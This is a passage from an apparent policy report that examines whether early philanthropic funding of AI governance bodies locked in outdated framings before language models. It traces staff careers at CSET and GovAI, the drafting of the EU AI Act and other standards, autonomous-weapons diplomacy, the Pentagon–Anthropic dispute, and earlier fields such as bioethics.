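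The initiative seems to have faded out before language models became a public issue. Joi Ito, who ran the MIT Media Lab, resigned in September 2019 over the lab's financial ties to Jeffrey Epstein. By about 2020 the initiative's director, Tim Hwang, had moved to CSET, which had years of funding left, to study the geopolitics of computing hardware and the future of media manipulation. His work on media manipulation continued the initiative's interest in public information, and CSET soon had access to a language model that could write fake news.

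That looks more like ordinary waste than lock-in. Some of the $27 million probably paid for useful research on courts and news, but by 2023 the fund no longer existed, so it could not support any framing. The result might have been different if the donors had founded independent institutes with permanent staff. The initiative belonged to two university centres that had other income and interests, so nobody's job depended on continuing work on its three subjects.

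A broad mandate therefore helped CSET, GovAI and the Future of Life Institute, but an organisation also needed money it could spend on the new subject and someone with the authority to reassign people to it. Open Philanthropy's early grantees had the freedom that Berger and Oehlsen described. The ethics fund, however, limited its first round to three applications of AI, so a researcher with a grant to study self-driving cars would have needed another grant to study GPT-3.

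### Where CSET's founders were in 2023

CSET's research focus could have changed because new staff replaced old, even if its founders' own interests stayed the same. Open Philanthropy's page on the founding grant names Matheny and seven colleagues. Four of them were still at CSET in 2023.

| Founding team member | Background | Post in 2023 | Main work in 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jason Matheny | Intelligence research | Head of RAND | Advised Congress on licensing and other AI rules |
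| Dewey Murdick | Data science | Executive director of CSET | Ran CSET; testified on AI risk |
| Helen Toner | AI policy and China | CSET; OpenAI's board until November | AI policy |
| William Hannas | Chinese technology | CSET | Chinese technology |
| Tessa Baker | Research and operations | CSET | Communications |
| Ben Buchanan | Cybersecurity | White House | Company commitments and the executive order on AI |
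| Michael Sulmeyer | Military cyber policy | US Army | Cyber policy |
| Jamie Baker | National security law | Syracuse University | National security law |

Buchanan, a cybersecurity scholar in 2017, is the clearest example of someone who changed subject, studying GPT-3 by 2021 and advising the president on AI in 2023. Matheny and Toner also worked on advanced AI in 2023, but they had been worried about it before CSET existed, so they had no outdated framing to give up. Hannas, Sulmeyer and Jamie Baker stayed close to the fields they came from. The founders adapted less than CSET's publications would suggest, because a think tank can produce work on language models with a few interested people while several of its founders carry on much as before.

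Hannas's case also shows why continuity is hard to judge. CSET's team on Chinese technology, which Hannas has led, argues that China is pursuing artificial general intelligence in several ways while American companies concentrate on generative AI. Hannas and a colleague wrote that the success of the Chinese company DeepSeek had led Westerners to imagine that large statistical models were China's only path. His persistence will look outdated to someone who thinks only language models matter, but it will look like foresight if some other method turns out to matter.

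Turnover in the wider staff was high. The team page from about 2020, preserved in LittleSis' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology and Georgetown University*, listed 55 people. Ten of them were still on the staff in mid-2026, according to CSET's *Our Team*, and another had a non-resident post. This is roughly what would remain if a quarter left each year (0.75⁶ ≈ 0.18). Ordinary employees probably left more slowly, because the early list includes students, visitors and former officials with honorary fellowships. Most of the centre's first recruits were still no longer running its research in 2026, but the top post had gone to Toner, who had been there from the start. She took over from Murdick in September 2025, according to CSET's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025).

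### The people who went into government

Some staff who left CSET had more influence on AI policy than those who stayed. In 2021 CSET reported that Matheny had taken senior technology posts at the White House and that Tarun Chhabra, a former senior fellow, had become senior director for technology and national security. Buchanan joined them the same year. According to the Aspen Security Forum's *Tarun Chhabra*, Chhabra led policy development on export controls and inbound and outbound investment, among other things, and stayed until 2025. Buchanan became President Biden's special adviser on AI in June 2023, according to Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024). That was early enough for him to work on the voluntary commitments that 15 American companies eventually made and on that autumn's executive order.

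The Intergovernmental Personnel Act made these moves easier. It lets a university or non-profit lend an expert to the federal government and go on paying the salary. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, from documents obtained under freedom of information law, that Matheny recruited Buchanan this way. Georgetown paid Buchanan, and the government reimbursed it each month. The arrangement suits people who have an employer to return to, and early funding can keep experts in such jobs until a government wants them.

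It is less clear how much of this CSET made possible. Matheny had been an assistant director of national intelligence, and Chhabra had worked at the National Security Council and the Pentagon. Both could well have joined the Biden administration from other jobs. Five of the eight founders had already held government posts, so Open Philanthropy partly paid for contacts they already had. The grant probably mattered more to junior people. CSET's stated goals included preparing staff and students for policy careers, and a research analyst who learned about language models there in 2021 might otherwise have learned about something else.

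Remco Zwetsloot worked at both GovAI and CSET before co-founding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays for technology specialists to work in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Horizon's senior director for programmes also came from CSET. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Horizon fellows were working on AI or biosecurity for all three of the senators closest to Chuck Schumer on AI legislation. Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows. CSET's founding grant may therefore have helped to create a second organisation, which opened just in time for the surge of interest in AI policy.

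Politico also collected complaints about this network that reverse the usual worry about lock-in. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who helped write the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said of effective altruists' work with students that "these are viewpoints that get locked in place for a long time." Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that the focus on catastrophe would steer Congress away from bias, misinformation and privacy. Both objected that people who expected catastrophe had arrived first with money and were crowding out those who studied harms already happening. Neither accused the early grantees of clinging to narrow AI. Venkatasubramanian thought Congress might give AI its attention only once, which would make such crowding out more serious.

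Open Philanthropy's spokesperson replied that many of its AI policy grantees did not share its concerns about catastrophe, and Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not pursue particular policies or choose its fellows by their views on long-term risk. CSET said that some of its researchers emphasised harms happening now. All three have a stake in the matter, but the record of grants before 2020 supports at least Open Philanthropy's claim. The complaint would be harder to dismiss if the early budget had been five or ten times larger, because there would have been more fellows and think tanks, and rival views would have been even harder to hear.

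More money would also have made a bigger political target, because a link between a donor, a think tank and a White House office is easy to attack even when everyone involved behaves properly. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz wrote to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders. He named Dustin Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, who had also invested in the AI company Anthropic. The Washington Examiner cautions that ties to CSET do not mean donors dictated anyone's opinions, and Buchanan told the paper that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

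### GovAI's early members

Companies hired more of GovAI's early people than governments did. Of ten who worked there in its first few years, only Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel, by then its director, were still there through 2023. Dafoe and Shevlane had gone to Google DeepMind, and Cullen O'Keefe to OpenAI. Jade Leung led governance work at OpenAI before joining the British government's AI taskforce in autumn 2023. Jeffrey Ding and Baobao Zhang were professors, and Zwetsloot was running Horizon. Carrick Flynn, who in 2017 had advised effective altruists to build careers and wait, had since worked at CSET and lost a 2022 congressional primary in Oregon.

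GovAI had lost most of its founding team by 2023, but members of that team kept working together. In May 2023 Shevlane was the first author of a paper proposing that developers test their models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking or manipulation, before deciding whether to train or release them. Dafoe, Garfinkel, Leung and Anderljung were among the co-authors. The five belonged to three organisations at the time, two of them AI companies. Their proposal was one of the more influential that year. A funder who measured capacity only by GovAI's payroll would have missed that the team's knowledge of and trust in one another had largely survived.

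These moves served philanthropists who wanted influence inside AI companies better than those who wanted independent advice for governments. People inside a company can change how it tests its products, which researchers at Oxford cannot do. But their employer has a commercial interest in the rules, and governments that wanted independent advice in 2023 had fewer experts to ask. People from CSET later joined AI companies too. Chhabra moved from the White House to Anthropic, and by 2026 was its head of national security policy, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Tarun Chhabra, Distinguished Visiting Fellow, Hoover Institution* (2026). Jack Clark, an early non-resident fellow at CSET while working for OpenAI, became one of Anthropic's founders. With larger budgets before 2020, philanthropists could have trained more such people, but AI companies could have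 hired them too.

The ten careers at GovAI are weak evidence of how specialists in narrow AI would have reacted to language models. None of the ten people was known for work on drone treaties or biased hiring software. They joined a small group that already expected AI to become very powerful, so the rapid improvement of language models confirmed what they had been saying. A lawyer who had spent ten years on the laws of war would have had much more to lose by starting again.

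### How far five cases can take the argument

Three of the five organisations changed subject, but this is a weak basis for estimating a general rate, because the result would be unsurprising whether adaptation is rather unusual or the norm. If the five were a random sample and only 30% of organisations would adapt, three or more of the five would still do so about 16% of the time. If 80% would adapt, three or fewer would do so about 26% of the time. The five are also not a random sample, since each was well known by 2020 and so had already succeeded at something.

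Organisations that failed to adapt are also harder to find. An institute that publishes on language models gets quoted and keeps its website up to date, while one that ran out of ideas in 2019 may leave only a grant record. Suppose funders had supported 20 groups, of which 10 adapted. A researcher who noticed 90% of the adapters but only 30% of the others would find nine and three, and conclude that 75% had adapted when only half had. Choosing cases by their early funding reduces this error. The ethics fund, for example, would probably have been left off a list of organisations that mattered in 2023.

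The evidence about careers has the same problem. People who became White House advisers or think tank directors are easy to trace. But of the 44 people on the 2020 list who had no post at CSET in 2026, those who returned to law firms or left AI policy do not appear in newspaper articles about their former colleagues' power.

A larger difficulty is that Open Philanthropy chose CSET with unusual care. It consulted leaders in defence, intelligence and policymaking about Matheny, and considered his combination of altruistic aims and government experience unique. It called the grant "the best chance we can expect to see for some time" to fill an important gap. If that was right, a funder with money for five such centres in 2016 could not have found five founders like him. The second centre would have had a slightly worse director, and the fifth might have been led by someone from a weapons or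 privacy group who wanted a bigger version of that group. CSET's record shows the results of heavily funding one of the best opportunities of the decade, and the next four centres might have looked more like the ethics fund.

The ethics fund most resembles a large, less selective expansion into narrow AI, and it faded without becoming an obstacle. The coalition against killer robots kept working on its own subject and did not interfere with work on others. These two cases, which did not adapt, are evidence that early money could be wasted or could stay committed to its original subject. Neither shows old organisations holding back new ones, which the lock-in argument requires. The clearest sign of anything like this is the complaint about crowding out, which concerned the organisations that adapted best.

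The organisations that adapted did not necessarily change policy. CSET's *Summer of AI Action* lists the Biden administration's moves on AI in 2023 beside the centre's own related work. It pairs the companies' voluntary commitments of 21 July with a post that CSET published the same day, and a government request for views on AI's risks with advice that CSET had submitted in March 2022. This is good evidence that CSET had relevant work ready, but officials may have used it or reached the same decisions without it. Semafor called Buchanan one of the key architects of the administration's limits on chip exports, which is a stronger claim to influence, but the Trump administration later rescinded one of the rules.

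Licensing is a harder test because so many of the right people were in place. Matheny recommended it to the House Science Committee and in the Washington Post. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded in 2020, also supported it. Jeff Alstott, who had worked with Matheny in the White House and then at RAND, said in April 2023 that he had shown a detailed proposal to about 40 congressional staff from both parties. In September, Alstott and Murdick testified to a Senate panel about the long-term risks of AI, and Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Congress did not pass a licensing law, even though these experienced people had a finished proposal in the year when it was most willing to listen.

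## Laws and standards drafted before language models

Congress passed no licensing law in 2023, but the European Union was already working on its AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in April 2021, ten months after GPT-3 and 19 months before ChatGPT. An outdated framing might last longer in a law than in a research institute, since only a new majority can amend a law. The AI Act is a good test of this because its dated drafts show what legislators changed after the proposal.

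### Sorting AI by its purpose

*Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023) calls a system's purpose one of the foundations of the Commission's draft. The Commission wanted to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and listed others as high-risk, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Anyone selling software for these high-risk uses would have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make sure that people could oversee it. Makers of chatbots would mostly only have to make sure that users knew they were talking to a machine, which suggests that chatbots looked fairly harmless in early 2021.

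Such rules work for software that ranks job applicants, which can do the same damage whatever method it uses, but they leave regulators with two bad options for LLMs. If regulators treat an LLM as having no intended purpose, it falls outside every high-risk category, and its maker has almost no duties. If they treat it as intended for anything users might do with it, almost every LLM is high-risk, and its maker has to prepare for hiring, exam marking and border control all at once. The Council of the EU, where member governments negotiate, considered a version of each option within six months.

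Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) records that Slovenia, which chaired the Council in late 2021, circulated a new Article 52a on 29 November. It would have kept general-purpose systems outside the law unless someone combined them with a high-risk application. A company that built hiring software on top of a model would have carried most of the burden of complying, even if it had never seen the model's training data. Kazim, Güçlütürk and colleagues (2022), in *Proposed EU AI Act—Presidency compromise text*, found much of the Commission's original text largely unchanged, although Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* notes that the Council had also narrowed the definition of AI to leave out more traditional software.

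In *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum welcomed the new legislative article because it brought the regulation of general AI up for discussion for the first time. Although the article exempted these systems, legislators found the category easier to regulate once it had a name.

France took over as chair in January 2022 and on 13 May proposed to delete the exemption. Under its proposal, makers of general-purpose systems that might be used for high-risk purposes would have some of the same duties as makers of high-risk systems, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022). So a Council chair wanted the law to cover general-purpose AI six months before ChatGPT. The Future of Life Institute had asked for this in August 2021, but the drafts do not show whether its request made any difference.

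Both presidencies were thinking of more than LLMs. They gave image and speech recognition as examples of general-purpose functions, and Slovenia's list included translation. A translation program does only one task, but many kinds of business can use it. The drafters seem to have had in mind components that companies build into other products. They later kept the term "general-purpose" but changed its meaning.

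### The rush to add language models

The Council adopted its position in December 2022, days after ChatGPT's release. It left the Commission to work out later how the high-risk rules should apply to general-purpose systems. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the popularity of ChatGPT and similar systems surprised EU legislators in 2023. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted amendments that proposed separate duties for "foundation models", large models on which other companies build products. Digital Watch's *EU AI Act* (2023) sets these amendments beside the Council's text.

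The negotiators then had to merge the texts. In November, France, Germany and Italy argued that codes of conduct should replace binding rules for foundation models. France was now resisting a policy it had helped start 18 months earlier. A note from the Council of the EU (2023) for the fifth round of talks still listed these models among twelve topics to settle. The fourth version of the *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, still contained new wording on which duties to waive for models released under open-source licences. Negotiators reached a deal within three days of that draft.

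The final Act covers any model that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform many distinct tasks, regardless of how it is sold. A program that only translates would no longer qualify. Makers of these models must give information to regulators and to companies that build on the models, with some exceptions for open-source models. If a model poses "systemic risk", its maker must also test it for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is powerful enough for these extra duties if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

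A common estimate for training a language model is six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) multiplied by each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about

6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) ≈ 3 × 10²³ operations,

or roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. The best-known language model of April 2021 would therefore have escaped the heaviest duties. A drafter who had set a threshold then, with GPT-3 as the example of a dangerous model, would probably have set it far too low for 2023. The Act lets the Commission change the number without a new law, a sensible precaution with a measure that will age.

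The late addition probably didn't delay the Act much. The Act entered into force in August 2024, 40 months after the Commission proposed it. The EU's general data protection law took 52 months, even without a surprise on the scale of ChatGPT.

It did more harm to the Act's coherence. The Act now divides AI both by purpose and by whether it is a model or a system, meaning a product that a company builds by adding an interface and other parts to a model. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) had to invent the term "specific purpose AI" for everything that is not general-purpose, because the Act has no word for it. The Act didn't need one in 2021, when that was what "AI" meant. The line between a model and a system is also unclear enough that *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) proposes a framework for drawing it, more than a year after the Act entered into force.

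Suppose a small firm pastes 50 CVs into a general chatbot and asks it to rank them. The model's maker has the duties that come with a general-purpose model. But the hiring rules may treat the firm as the provider of a high-risk system because it gave the chatbot that purpose, even though it cannot inspect the training data.

This is untidy but only weak evidence of lock-in. Legislators kept the 2021 approach for hiring and loan software, where the reasons for it still hold, and wrote separate rules for general-purpose models, including LLMs.

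### The older rules take effect last

The late additions have also taken effect sooner. Duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the law firm CMS. The main high-risk duties, which date from the Commission's first draft, were due to follow a year later. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices and toys. Banks and employers will start following these rules more than six and a half years after the Commission proposed them.

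The delay had little to do with language models. Freshfields, another law firm, explains that the harmonised standards, technical documents companies need to show they comply, would not be ready in time. CMS adds that member states were slow to set up their national authorities. The rules for general-purpose models depended less on standards and national authorities, since few companies train the largest models and the Commission's own AI Office supervises them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the July 2026 amendment gave that office a bigger role in enforcement.

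The amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, is the best test so far of how easily the EU can change the Act. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 and it entered into force on 27 July 2026, about eight months later. That is fast for a law, but most of the changes gave businesses more time or lighter duties, which are easier for industry to accept than new obligations. Legislators also banned AI that generates child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The bans begin on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. So legislators could add a simple rule about a new harm within months, but they did not try to rebuild the Act's basic structure.

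### Guidance that is easier to revise

Voluntary texts should be easier to revise, because nobody faces a fine under them. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019, asking governments and developers for transparency, safety and accountability, among other things. In November 2023 the members revised the OECD's definition of an AI system, adding "content" to the examples of output and dropping the condition that humans define the system's objectives. In May 2024 they revised the principles themselves, adding more on misinformation and on people's ability to override or shut down a system that misbehaves.

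The US standards agency, NIST, published its framework for managing AI risk in January 2023. Congress had ordered it two years earlier, and NIST had drafted most of it before ChatGPT was released. In the framework, NIST asks users to record what a system is for, as the Commission did in its proposal. When that proved too narrow for chatbots, NIST kept the framework unchanged and published a companion document, the generative AI profile, in July 2024. The profile describes 12 risks, including confident false statements and help with making biological or chemical weapons, and suggests about 200 actions organisations can take in response.

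| Step | Binding | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD changes its definition of AI | No | November 2023 | 11 |
| EU negotiators agree on the AI Act | Not yet | December 2023 | 12 |
| OECD revises its AI Principles | No | May 2024 | 17 |
| NIST publishes its generative AI profile | No | July 2024 | 20 |
| AI Act enters into force | Yes | August 2024 | 20 |
| General-purpose duties apply | Yes | August 2025 | 32 |

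The voluntary texts had a smaller lead over the law than one might expect. Companies could use the NIST profile as soon as it was published, a year before the EU's duties applied, but EU negotiators had agreed on their text before NIST finished. The negotiators could move quickly because the Act was still a draft.

Non-binding texts can also bring new ideas into law. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) notes that the EU took its definition of an AI system from the OECD. The final AI Act closely follows the OECD's wording of November 2023. An expert who helped the OECD revise that one sentence would have influenced a binding law for 27 countries without campaigning for it.

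### Autonomous weapons at the United Nations

The AI Act does not cover national security, so campaigners against autonomous weapons have had to seek restrictions elsewhere. Since 2014, governments have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a few countries can block an agreement.

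In 2023 countries asked a group of experts to draft elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be legally binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) describes how the Netherlands, which chaired the group, kept revising a single text. In September 2025 Brazil announced on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate from that text, and a year later more than 70 countries held that position. On 5 September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a text that defines lethal autonomous weapons, according to Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

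Supporters hoped for a treaty soon afterwards. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Peru's ambassador proposed 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft ready by 2028. During the November conference that was to decide the matter, the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

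The conference ended in the early hours of 21 November, and participants described the result differently. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces a news report that the United States and others had opposed a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban, and that Stop Killer Robots was disappointed. It also reproduces a statement by the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, welcoming a mandate to start drafting an instrument to regulate the weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the mandate to negotiate binding rules was not clear and immediate. These accounts are compatible, since diplomats may now draft an agreement but have not promised to make it binding.

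In 13 years, the campaign has won wide support and a definition, but no treaty. Progress has been slow because powerful armed forces want to keep their options open, not because of language models. They would have wanted this whichever kind of AI guided the weapons.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic, a language-model company, came into conflict with the US government over autonomous weapons. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, according to a court order reprinted by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog. In July 2025 it awarded Anthropic and three competitors contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) cites reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

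That month Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the words "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic accepted most military work but wanted to keep its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute, based on the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept the wording, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude a supplier whose products might expose it to dangers such as spying or sabotage. The department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and began removing Claude from its systems.

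Amodei accepted that autonomous weapons might be critical for national defence, but argued that current frontier AI was "simply not reliable enough" to run them. In 2015 Percy Liang and Thomas Dietterich had received grants to study a closely related problem, how a system behaves when conditions differ from those it was tested in. The dispute was about what the Pentagon might do later, since the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon had put any frontier model in an autonomous weapon.

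Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. On 27 August a federal judge in California set aside one designation as unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) objected on behalf of the America First Policy Institute that the judge had given too little weight to the uncertainty when a crucial supplier keeps control over lawful military uses of its product. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's conclusion that continuing to use Claude was a security risk.

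Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

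The law behind the Washington ruling dates from 2018, when legislators were worried about foreign suppliers such as Huawei and Kaspersky. Two judges have now found it broad enough to cover an American company that wanted limits on how the military used its language model. Its supporters probably did not expect it to reach nearly that far, which is a reason to doubt that broadly worded laws age well.

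### Outdated or early

Weapons specialists hired in 2016 would by 2026 have been working on one of the main disputes between a leading AI company and its government, although in 2023 a funder could reasonably have regarded hiring them as a mistake. The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The definition does not depend on the technology, so it would cover a drone guided by an LLM as well as one guided by the image-recognition software of 2016.

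The framing was therefore at least partly early rather than outdated. Experts in the laws of war could have explained in 2026 what human control over such a drone would require. They might have known less about why an LLM fails, and their training would not have prepared them for the surveillance half of the dispute. Funding them early would also have been expensive. At $200,000 a year each, 30 specialists would have cost $60 million over ten years, slightly more than CSET's founding grant, and much of their work would have gone unread in the meantime.

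An early campaign for an American law on autonomous weapons might have mattered a great deal. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "any lawful use", so the law determined how much Anthropic would have had to concede. If Congress had required a person to approve every target, the Pentagon's own wording would have excluded fully autonomous weapons. Instead, a Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not always mean that a person chooses the target. Congress has required the Pentagon to report changes to the directive within 30 days and to send annual reports on the weapons until 2029, but has left the directive's content to the department. This is the best argument here for funding advocacy before a subject is fashionable. But funding might not have been enough to win such a law, since the US government was still resisting a binding mandate in Geneva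 in 2026.

### Paying for laws and paying for people

A successful European campaign could have backfired by producing a law too soon. If heavy funding had brought the Commission's proposal forward by three years, to April 2018, and the law had still taken 40 months, the Act would have entered into force in August 2021, three months before Slovenia's article on general-purpose AI. Legislators would have had to reopen a finished law to deal with ChatGPT, and companies that had just paid to comply with it would have had reason to oppose a new structure. The Omnibus shows that the EU can reopen a law within a year, but only for changes that are easier to agree on.

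Having no bill was also a handicap. EU negotiators agreed on binding duties for general-purpose models a year after ChatGPT's release, partly because they could add them to a draft law, even though that draft was designed for narrow AI. In Washington, advocates of licensing had no draft to build on. The missing bill can't explain the whole difference, since American politics differs in many other ways and most of the companies concerned are American. Still, advocacy based on an old framing can be useful if the law is unfinished when the technology changes.

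A funder in 2016 could not have planned for that timing, but could have paid for people able to take advantage of it. Between November 2021 and December 2023, the negotiators produced at least five texts that treated general-purpose AI differently. A campaign with one fixed demand could have supported whichever text came closest to it. A lawyer in Brussels who understood both product law and GPT-3 could have suggested better wording for all five, and then helped the Commission write its guidance.

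Saif Khan, who mapped the chip supply chain at CSET, is a small example of this flexibility. On 12 March 2026, three days after Anthropic sued, he was among the people and organisations that asked the Washington court to hear their arguments in support of the company. The brief shows how fast an experienced analyst can turn to a new subject, but it is little evidence of influence, since the court ruled against Anthropic.

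The two kinds of spending also overlap more than a budget would show. Campaigners who closed their offices when the AI Act passed in 2024 would have been absent when the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems in 2026. A philanthropist who wants a law to have an effect has to keep paying people long after the vote, and those people can learn about new technology as it arrives.

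## Other fields that were built up before their moment came

Before AI governance, philanthropists had supported other fields that the public took little interest in at the time. In medicine, law and arms control, foundations and governments paid small groups of specialists for years, and historians know what those specialists did once their expertise was needed. None of these fields closely resembles AI governance, but each shared one of its difficulties, such as early rules that outlasted the people who wrote them or a danger that differed from the one people had planned for.

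In Open Philanthropy's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, Muehlhauser (2017) examined young fields that philanthropists had tried to grow, chosen partly for their similarity to AI risk research in mid-2016. He read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields quickly, and warned that his impressions of the others were even more likely to be wrong.

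### Bioethics and the gap that doctors left

Until the 1960s, American doctors settled questions of medical ethics among themselves. Heart transplants then raised new questions, such as when a donor counts as dead. There were also scandals, including the Tuskegee experiment, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Most doctors did not want to spend time on these matters, so theologians and philosophers took them up and began to call themselves bioethicists.

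Rockefeller money helped start the Hastings Center in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University in 1971. The founders of the Hastings Center had expected a staff of four or five at most, but by the end of the 1970s it had 15 people and a budget of nearly $1 million a year. Muehlhauser estimates that funders spent $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. If his figures aren't adjusted for inflation, they equal very roughly $45 million to $90 million in 2016 dollars, a little less than the low end of what this report counts as heavy funding.

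When Congress set up a commission on research with human subjects in 1974, the new institutes had people who could staff it. Tom Beauchamp, a philosopher at the Georgetown institute, joined the staff and was the main author of the Belmont Report, the commission's statement of principles, while also writing a textbook with a colleague. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did, and their teachers could use Beauchamp's textbook.

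Muehlhauser thinks the early laws and court decisions still have an outsized effect. Bioethicists themselves, however, have changed a good deal. Theologians led the field at first. According to Daniel Callahan, a co-founder of the Hastings Center, secular philosophers entered it in the mid-1970s and were so dismissive of the theologians that he struggled to get the two groups to tolerate each other at meetings. Many bioethicists are now openly utilitarian, which few of the founders were. Bioethicists' views have changed faster than the rules, as one would expect if laws are harder to change than research agendas.

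Muehlhauser calls his own account a gross oversimplification. He thinks bioethics would have grown much more slowly without philanthropists but cannot be sure, and he says the funders "got lucky" in how much their early efforts achieved. Much of that luck was that nobody else was trying to do the work. In *Before Bioethics* (2013), Robert Baker argues that the American Medical Association created a vacuum by leaving ethical judgements to each doctor's conscience. Doctors still objected to outsiders, but they had no alternative to offer. In 1968 the surgeon Christiaan Barnard, who had just performed the first human heart transplant, told a Senate hearing that a commission on such questions would be "an insult to your doctors". In Europe, by contrast, medical associations had kept their authority. The Dutch association negotiated rules on euthanasia with the legal authorities without involving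 bioethicists in any major decision. This suggests that money would not have been enough in the United States without the vacuum Baker describes.

Washington had a similar gap in 2016, when few officials or companies were working on rules for catastrophic risks from AI. A well-funded group might have become the recognised experts before the companies hired hundreds of lobbyists. Its first ideas, including any bad ones, could then have lasted for decades. The Belmont principles have aged fairly well partly because they are so general. Under them, researchers should respect people, do good and be fair, and no particular drug or operation is mentioned. A 1974 rule about who should get a kidney machine would have been much less useful to someone editing genes.

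### Nanotechnology and cryonics

Eric Drexler popularised the word "nanotechnology" in a 1986 book about tiny machines that would build almost anything by placing atoms one at a time. Advocates of the idea got a lot of press attention before they had done much laboratory work, and they were dismissive of chemists, who resented it. In December 2003 the chemist and Nobel laureate Richard Smalley argued in a trade journal that such machines were impossible. Two days later President Bush signed a law that allotted $3.7 billion to nanotechnology. None of it was earmarked for Drexler's kind, and the money went to chemists and materials scientists.

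Cryonicists, who freeze dead people in the hope that future doctors can revive them, had a similar quarrel with cryobiologists, who study the effects of cold on living tissue. By one cryonicist's account, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds, kept them out of professional societies and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser notes that this account may be biased, and he is very uncertain whether the quarrels made much difference. Both fields may have stayed small simply because people doubted their central claims.

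Open Philanthropy saw signs of the same trouble in AI. In 2016 it wrote that the research institute MIRI had often communicated in ways that made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid to work on it in case others associated them with MIRI. A large publicity campaign at that time could have made this worse. But the damage would have been to the field's reputation, and would have had little to do with narrow AI. It might also have faded, because by 2023 anyone who doubted that AI could become very capable could try a chatbot, while chemists such as Smalley never had a molecular assembler to examine.

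### Conservative lawyers and their donors

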